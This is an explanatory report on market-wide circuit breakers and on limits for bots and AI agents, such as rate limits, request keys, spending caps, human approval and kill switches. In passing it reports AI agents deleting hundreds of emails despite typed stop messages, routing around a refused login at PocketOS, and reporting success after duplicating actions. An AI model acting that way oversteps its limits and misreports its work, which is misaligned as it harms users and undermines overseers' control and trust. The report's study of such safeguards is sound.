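China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. Trading paused if the market fell 5% and ended for the day if it fell 7%. The market reached both limits on 4 and 7 January, two of the first four trading days under the rule, and the authorities quickly withdrew it.

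The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to hurry before a small further fall stopped trading until the next day. In 2016 a committee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market's loss approached 7%. Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge that the breakers failed, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

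Something similar happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the Dow Jones fell 350 points, or 4.5%, and set off the first market-wide halt at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945. Exchanges concluded that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the threat of an early close might have added to the selling.

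These cases fit the theory but don't prove it. Both markets were already falling when the first halt began, and bad news alone could have pushed them to the second threshold. The Chinese rule was also in force so briefly that researchers have only two days of halts to study.

In 1998, US exchanges raised the first threshold for a market-wide trading halt to a 10% fall. The Dow fell about 9% in the flash crash of 2010, which did not trigger a market-wide halt. In 2012, the exchanges adopted the present thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%.

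### The four halts of March 2020

The present thresholds were first triggered at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in a ten-day period, according to the exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Halt began (Eastern) | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
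| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

(All changes are from the previous trading day's close.)

The index fell further after every halt, so the halts didn't stop the declines. The exchanges argue that the halts calmed the market in other ways. Quoted prices were less volatile once trading resumed, and all the shares in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The halts also took effect on time for more than 9,000 securities. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, likewise found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts.

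Both studies come from organisations whose members run circuit breakers. They also compare the market before and after a halt, but the market might have calmed down without one. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, when trading is usually volatile. A fair test would compare these days with days that had equally bad news and no halt, but there were none.

Hui Chen, the economist who led the work on the magnet effect, sees March 2020 differently. He saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the threshold, and thinks it would probably have been fine without halts, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Prices were falling because a pandemic was closing much of the economy, and in that situation a halt delays a justified fall.

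The halts also exposed poor coordination between the stock and futures markets. CME, which runs the E-mini's exchange, didn't receive the automatic message that stopped the stock exchanges. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays. That volume was small, but high-frequency traders can make many trades in a minute.

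CME later widened the E-mini's overnight limit from 5% to 7%, because the contract had hit the old limit before three of the four halts. It also began letting the E-mini resume trading five minutes before shares do, so that traders have a price to go by when the stock exchanges reopen. Traders lacked that kind of information in August 2015.

### Is the magnet effect real?

The exchanges' review found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March before rising again, and that after three of the halts the index settled between the two thresholds. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold but didn't reach it.

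This is a weak test because the theory predicts that selling speeds up as a halt approaches, not that the price must then reach the threshold or stay there. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the opening, which left no time to observe whether selling sped up. 18 March was the only day the index approached the threshold slowly, over about two hours.

Chen and colleagues looked for this acceleration directly, using records of E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. Volatility rose most steeply close to the threshold.

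Their method provides far more data than the four halts do, but the market nears a threshold only after a large fall, and large falls tend to be volatile with or without a breaker. A sharper test would compare equal falls just before and just after 3:25 p.m., when the 7% and 13% thresholds stop applying. Such falls are too rare for this test, because the S&P 500 has lost 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962.

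Researchers have more cases to study in markets that limit how far each stock can move in a day, but their results conflict. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus. It cites one study of Korean shares that found a magnet effect, in which prices accelerate toward the limit as they approach it, and another of US Treasury bond futures in which prices tended to reverse near the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down near the limit in China, where the market-wide breaker had failed in 2016. A limit on one stock leaves investors free to trade all the others, so they may have less reason to rush.

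The magnet effect is probably real in some markets, but its size is unknown. It is a good reason to avoid tight thresholds and long halts. Chen also advises against relying on price alone and suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorder.

### Halting a market or stopping one program

A trading halt stops everyone, including people whose trades would have corrected the mistake. It doesn't identify the faulty program or switch it off. Knight Capital's router kept trading in 2012 despite pauses in five stocks, and the program selling E-minis in 2010 kept selling after the five-second pause.

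The best evidence on halts comes from August 2015 and March 2020, and it is of little use for judging whether halts stop cascades that start with an error. Both episodes began with real news, so there was no mistaken order to find and cancel. Even if the March 2020 halts had worked perfectly, that would show only that a pause helps people digest bad news.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market of programmed traders, some of which sold when prices fell past a set level. Pausing trade generally worked about as well as a price limit. It did better only when erroneous orders had caused the fall and the rule applied to individual stocks. Under a price limit, sell orders piled up just above the lowest allowed price. The result supports using pauses against errors, though it depends on how the researchers programmed the traders.

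The objections to market-wide halts don't apply to stopping one participant either. The magnet effect occurs only when investors know a halt is near and fear being locked in. If an exchange cuts off a single faulty program, everyone else can still trade, so they have no reason to sell early. A false alarm also does much less harm, because it interrupts one firm instead of the whole market.

A halt on one exchange cannot end every cascade. The liquidation software behind the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 responds to prices, and coins trade on many exchanges. If one exchange paused trading, selling could continue on the others.

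### Trading through the night

On Sunday 6 December 2026, US stock exchanges began trading for 23 hours a day, five days a week. The new session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time. Some private trading venues already operated at night, but overnight trading is thin. It made up about 0.8% of the value of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to Randall (2026), in *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*. For companies in the S&P 500, the gap between the best buying and selling prices is about three times as wide at night as during the day. A mistaken order will therefore usually move the price further at night than the same order would during the day.

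The market-wide thresholds don't apply at these hours because the halt system starts tracking the S&P 500 at 9:30 a.m. Instead, each stock has a temporary overnight price band, which the SEC approved in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The band is based on the day's official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and runs from 20% below the lower of those prices to 20% above the higher.

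If a stock closes at $25 and last trades at $24 in the evening, it can trade overnight between $19.20 and $30. The daytime band around $25 is $2.50 wide, less than a quarter of the width of the overnight band. But the overnight band is fixed until 4 a.m., so a slow, steady fall in the price can't lower it.

A stock that reaches the edge of its overnight band doesn't pause automatically. The exchange that lists it may choose to halt trading, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the band, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the session. This avoids the repeated pauses of August 2015, but a person has to notice a problem in the middle of the night, and until then a faulty program can keep trading anywhere within the band.

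Two other rules offer some protection. Overnight traders must name the worst price they will accept, so their orders can't execute at whatever price is left, as some sell orders did at one cent in 2010. Nasdaq can also cancel clearly erroneous trades in the night session, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours*. The price bands apply equally to orders from people, trading algorithms and AI agents, so they don't help to find an agent trading by mistake at ordinary prices.

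Speakers at an SEC roundtable in September warned that a fixed band could leave stocks trading at unrealistic prices, as Clancy (2026) reports in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*. If a company announces at 10 p.m. that its main product has failed, making its shares worth 40% less, the lowest allowed price would still be only about 20% down. Buyers would have no reason to pay that much, and owners would have to wait until 4 a.m. to sell.

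The exchanges set the bands at 20% because private overnight venues already used that figure. The SEC calls the bands a first step, and the exchanges will propose permanent rules after collecting data on overnight trading. Their first report on a full quarter will cover January to March 2027.

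## Which limits work for bots and AI agents, and who should hold them?

Software engineers have long used circuit breakers that stop one program instead of a whole market. Such a breaker sits between a program and a service that the program calls, and it has three states:

- Closed: requests go through, and the breaker counts failures. (In an electrical circuit, too, current flows only when the circuit is closed.)
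- Open: after too many failures, the breaker rejects every request instead of sending it.
- Half-open: after a waiting time, the breaker lets one trial request through. It closes if the trial succeeds and reopens for another waiting time if the trial fails.

(Some AI researchers use the same name for an unrelated technique that changes a model's internal activations to prevent harmful output.)

Suppose a program sends 20 requests a second to a database, and its breaker opens after five failures in a row and waits 30 seconds before letting another request through. If the database fails for ten minutes, the program would send it 12,000 requests without a breaker, even without retries. With the breaker, it sends the first five requests and then one every 30 seconds, or about 25 in total. However, the program may keep rejecting requests for up to 30 seconds after the database has recovered.

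A breaker can also open when it shouldn't. If 10% of requests fail at random, five in a row will fail about once every 111,000 requests, or every hour and a half at this rate. The breaker then blocks 600 requests, 540 of which would have succeeded. Raising the threshold to six failures would make these false halts a tenth as common and, in a real outage, delay the breaker by only a twentieth of a second.

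The main weakness of this design is that it counts only errors. Tay's posts, Knight Capital's orders and the deletion at PocketOS were all valid requests that succeeded, so the breaker would have stayed closed and let them through.

### Which limit stops which kind of error?

| Limit | What it interrupts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software circuit breaker | Repeated calls to a failing service | The harmful requests succeed |
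| Rate limit | Fast sequences of actions | One action does all the damage, or a loop runs slowly |
| Random delays and retry budgets | Surges of retries | An agent writes a new request instead of retrying |
| Request keys | Duplicate actions | The repeat carries a different key |
| Loop detection | Feedback loops | The loop passes through a system that drops the count |
| Caps on turns and spending | Loops and costly repetition | The cap misses part of the loop, or stops useful work |
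| Narrow access tokens | Wide damage from one command | The token still covers the harmful command |
| Delayed deletion | Irreversible damage | Nobody notices in time |
| Human approval | Actions a person can recognise as wrong | People approve from habit or can't see the consequences |
| Kill switch | Anything still running | Nobody uses it in time |

None of these directly reduces fan-out. Reducing it directly requires a cap on recipients, such as a rule that a person must confirm any message to more than 1,000 people.

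### Rate limits and retries

A rate limit gives people time to react to an error, though it doesn't prevent one. Summer Yue's agent deleted more than 200 emails before she stopped it. If her email service had let programs delete only ten messages a minute, those deletions would have taken at least 20 minutes. The same limit would have slowed the work she wanted, since clearing 5,000 old emails would have taken more than eight hours. A slow loop, such as the nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux, would never reach a rate limit.

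Retries need their own limits. With backoff, a program waits a random time before each retry, and the maximum wait grows after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. A retry budget caps retries as a share of all requests. If each of three layers may add at most 10%, the load on the database can rise by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Without a budget, four attempts at each layer could multiply the load by 64.

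These methods control the load on a service, but they don't make it safe to repeat an action that may already have worked. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found that a common type of automatic retry, with increasing delays, reduced the share of trials in which agents did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### Request keys

Li's study is the largest test of any limit discussed here. It tested agents based on nine recent models in 25,930 trials with six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. In most trials, something went wrong with one request. A record of what each service had really done showed whether the agent had repeated an action.

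When a service had carried out a request but its reply got lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of trials. Two weaker models did so in 18%. But checking fails if the request is merely late:

1. The agent sends a request and gets no answer in time.
2. It checks the service and finds nothing, because the service hasn't carried out the request yet.
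3. It sends the request again.
4. The service carries out the first request as well as the second.

The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these trials. When the network delivered a single request twice, they duplicated it in 74%, because no error alerted them. Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee an action runs exactly once unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. When requests were always 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes before checking worked in 99% of trials. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait worked in only 84%, and the average trial took about 50 simulated minutes.

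A request key, a unique code that lets a service recognise a repeat, prevents most duplicate actions if the agent uses the same key for every retry. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of trials without any software forcing them to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

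Agents reported success in 90% of the trials in which they had duplicated something, so operators can't rely on these reports in place of a record. The strongest models duplicated actions less often when a service offered no way to check (13%) than when it did (about 30%), because they usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check. These percentages describe what happens after a simulated fault and don't measure how often faults occur.

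Software can also generate the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. With hour-long blocks, a request at 9:59 and its retry at 10:01 get different keys, so the service may carry out both. Two genuine orders for the same item at 9:10 and 9:40 get the same key, so the service ignores the second. An AI agent that rewords an email before resending it also changes the key. It is safer to create the key once, when the agent first decides to act, and store it until the action succeeds.

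### Loop detection

A platform can stop a loop by having each message carry a count of how many times it has been round. AWS Lambda, a service that runs a customer's code whenever a chosen event occurs, uses such a count. If the code responds to a message in a queue by putting another message in the same queue, it triggers itself. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda stops the chain after about 16 runs. The check is on by default. At Tay's speed, 16 runs would take less than four seconds.

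The count continues only if every service in the loop passes it on. Four other AWS services do, but the database DynamoDB doesn't, and neither do programs built with older versions of AWS's tools. An example published by AWS shows the count as a number in a hidden header, so when a loop branches, each branch may carry its own count. If so, and if each run sends two messages, a chain could reach 65,535 runs by the end of the sixteenth round. The warning email can arrive up to 3.5 hours late, although a usage metric records the stop immediately.

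The limit can also stop legitimate work. A function that downloads a 40-page list by triggering itself for each new page would stop after about 16 pages. AWS lets customers switch the limit off for such a function, but the function then has no protection if it gets stuck in a loop.

GitHub has a stricter rule for workflows, which are automated jobs that run after events such as a change to the code. Each workflow gets a temporary access token, and GitHub doesn't let most events caused with that token start another workflow. This sets the reproduction number, R, to 0, except for two commands that start workflows deliberately. If a workflow opens or updates a proposed code change, the resulting jobs wait until someone with write access approves them.

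GitHub's loop protection depends on which token a workflow uses. GitHub tells developers whose jobs run longer than 24 hours to use another credential, such as a personal access token. Events caused with that credential can start new workflows, so a developer who changes tokens to get past the time limit may remove the loop protection without realising it.

AI agents make counting harder, because a model that reads one message and writes another doesn't copy a hidden count. The agent's software would have to copy it, much as email programs should mark automatic replies under RFC 3834. There seems to be no published test of such counts among AI agents from different companies.

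### Caps on turns and spending

A cap on turns ends a loop whatever its cause, as long as the cap covers the whole loop. It may also end the task before the agent has produced anything useful.

A warning can reduce that waste. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about long videos in at most 125 steps. On 217 questions chosen because they tended to cause loops, the agent gave no answer to 32. When the software warned the model after it had used 65% of its steps, it answered every question, and accuracy rose from 35% to 43.8%. This method suits questions well because the agent can always give its best guess, but an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database has no equally good way to finish early.

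Caps on spending have a similar problem. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) mainly study attacks that run up a victim's bill, but they also tested caps on 24 ordinary tasks. With a fixed limit of $0.10 per task, the agent completed 13 tasks, and the cap interrupted 9. In a second version, the limit rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 when a separate program confirmed that the agent had reached certain milestones. The agent then completed 22 tasks with no interruptions, at an average cost of $0.113 instead of $0.099. It also had more money to spend, so a fixed limit of $0.16 might have done as well. But with milestones, an agent that was making no progress wouldn't get the extra money.

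When several agents share a budget, they can overspend if they all check the balance before any of their spending is deducted. Suppose five agents have $1 left between them. If each sees $1 and makes an 80-cent call, together they spend $4. Khan (2026) reproduced this fault in *Token Budgets*, and the agents exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it with three safer designs, including an ordinary counter with a lock that makes agents take turns.

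The software has to reserve money for each call before the price is known. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. If the software reserves 50 cents for a call that will cost 10 cents, the agent has to stop once less than 50 cents remains. The software can also reserve too little for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden text that the usual output limit may not cover.

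Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overspending across 21 open-source projects. Because Khan searched for them, the cases show that such failures recur but not how common they are.

### Narrow tokens and delayed deletion

Restricted access tokens and delayed deletion are often recommended but have barely been tested on AI agents. The argument for them is mostly logical. An agent can't use a permission it doesn't have, and a deletion that takes effect after 48 hours can be reversed until then.

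Narrow tokens and delays on deletion both have gaps. A narrow token may still cover the harmful command, as it might have at PocketOS. If an agent deletes something at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen.

An AI agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another route, as one did at PocketOS after a login problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, one interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with a different approach and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A narrow token therefore helps much less if the agent can read files that contain broader ones.

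### Human approval

Asking a person before each action sounds like the safest option. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested it with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan compared three systems:

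| System | Requests for approval per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who decided on each of an assistant's actions approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones (40%). That rate somewhat overstates the danger, because 30 of the approvals were for a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the rate was 32%. Twelve of the 34 people let the assistant delete a timesheet.

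The rules did worst because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited some people for this group later than the others, which weakens the comparison. Nobody in the study could lose real money or files, so people may be more careful in practice.

Fatigue doesn't explain these results well, since people who saw 10 requests approved slightly more of the unrequested actions than people who saw 18. It probably matters more in daily work, where a programmer may face hundreds of requests in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid the constant requests. In 31, the request didn't show what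 the action would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine but doesn't show the commands inside the file.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a request should show whether the user can undo the action. Software could then ask only about actions that are hard to reverse, so people would have fewer but more important decisions to make. None of these three studies tested whether people would make those decisions better.

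### Kill switches

A kill switch shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation, as Yue's typed messages to OpenClaw did. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, demonstrates a simple version with simulated costs. A runaway program makes five paid calls a second. Hemingway adds a flag that someone else can change, which the program checks before each call, and a cap of 50 calls. The cap alone would stop the program in ten seconds.

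Whether such a switch works depends on how it is built. Hemingway recommends that an agent stop if it can't read the flag, but the sample code lets it continue when the flag is missing. The sample also keeps the flag in a setting that a program normally reads only when it starts, so changing it later would have no effect. Hemingway suggests keeping the flag in a shared database for real use. This is one blogger's demonstration, and most other published material on kill switches for working agents is advice.

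Stopping an agent suddenly can leave work half done. If the agent has charged a customer but not yet created the order, the operator needs a record of completed steps to know what remains. Request keys also help, because a restarted agent can repeat the last step without charging the customer again.

### Should the operator or the platform hold the limit?

The operator is the person or company that runs the agent. Only the operator knows the task, so its software can block a deletion that the task doesn't require, even if the platform would accept it. The operator can also add up what the agent does across platforms. An agent that spends $400 at each of five shops may look normal to each shop, even if the operator meant it to spend $400 in total.

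A platform can measure the combined traffic of all its customers. If 1,000 operators each limit an agent to ten requests a second, they can all stay within their limits and together send 10,000 requests a second to one service. The company that runs the platform also knows what its commands do. Railway could have delayed the deletion at PocketOS whether or not the agent's owner had set any limits. A platform's refusal works even if the operator is asleep or has made a mistake in the agent's own safeguards.

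*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes a similar division. A company that runs every agent in a system can control all of them. Once its agents deal with those of other companies, it has to rely partly on shared rules. When they operate on the open internet, it depends on infrastructure that nobody fully governs. The report provides a framework for deciding who can act, but it doesn't test which controls work.

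Operators want their agents to finish the job, and platforms often earn money from every request, so each side may prefer the other to impose the limits. A sensible division would make platforms responsible for undo periods, request keys and limits on total traffic, and operators responsible for task limits, spending limits and the kill switch. The two sets of controls should overlap, because either side can fail.

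### The market access rule

Most investors in US shares have to send their orders to an exchange through a broker. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which makes the broker responsible for checking orders before they reach the exchange, even if a customer's own program sends them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011) requires the broker to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must also control these checks itself, with few exceptions.

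Suppose a broker limits a customer to $20 million of purchases. The customer's program malfunctions and starts buying $50,000 of shares 100 times a second. After 400 orders, or four seconds, it reaches the limit, and the broker's software rejects the next order. The broker doesn't have to know why the program is buying. The limit also gives some protection to the exchange and other investors, who know nothing about the customer.

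A broker can pass some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff said in 2014 that this is acceptable only if the customer is better placed to make the checks and isn't trading for itself. The second condition prevents the customer from running these checks on its own trades, when it would profit from weakening them.

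Knight Capital exposed a weakness in this arrangement because, as a broker, it both ran the faulty program and held the limits on it. The SEC found that when Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The rule had been in force for a year when the accident happened. Nobody can count how many other accidents it has prevented, because orders blocked by brokers usually leave no public trace.

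The rule would be hard to copy exactly for AI agents. Some agents have no equivalent of a broker, since a person can run OpenClaw at home and connect it directly to an email account. A company that hosts agents for customers could fill that role, because every command passes through its systems. But it couldn't add up harm the way a broker adds up orders in dollars, because a deleted database, an unwanted email and a false post have no common unit. The part of the rule that transfers best is the position of the check, outside the program that produced the command and immediately before the command is sent.

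### X's rules and the law on AI agents

X now combines duties for operators with a block of its own. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow automated replies only to people who have requested or clearly invited them. Bots may send only one reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. A bot that uses AI to write replies also needs X's written approval in advance. X requires developers to label automated accounts and link each one to an account that a person manages. It also advises them to detect words such as "stop" automatically, which would work even if a language model failed to follow the request.

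These rules depend on developers following them, but in February 2026 X added a limit that its API enforces. According to Dataconomy (2026), the API now rejects an automated reply unless the original poster has mentioned or quoted the replying account. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the limit covers the free plan and most paid ones but exempts Enterprise customers and public utility apps. The limit doesn't affect ordinary automated posts.

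The block is aimed at spam and would do less against loops. Two bots that mention each other in every reply both meet its condition. Tay also met the condition as reported, since it wrote the post it answered and had mentioned itself. The rule of one reply per interaction doesn't clearly help either, because R is 1 when each reply counts as a new interaction. Such a loop would run until it reached X's daily limits or somebody stopped it.

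As of late 2026, no law seems to give the operators or hosts of AI agents a general duty like the broker's. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to interrupt AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment. An agent that sorts email or edits code would usually fall outside that class, so the rules for it are mostly its platforms' terms of service.
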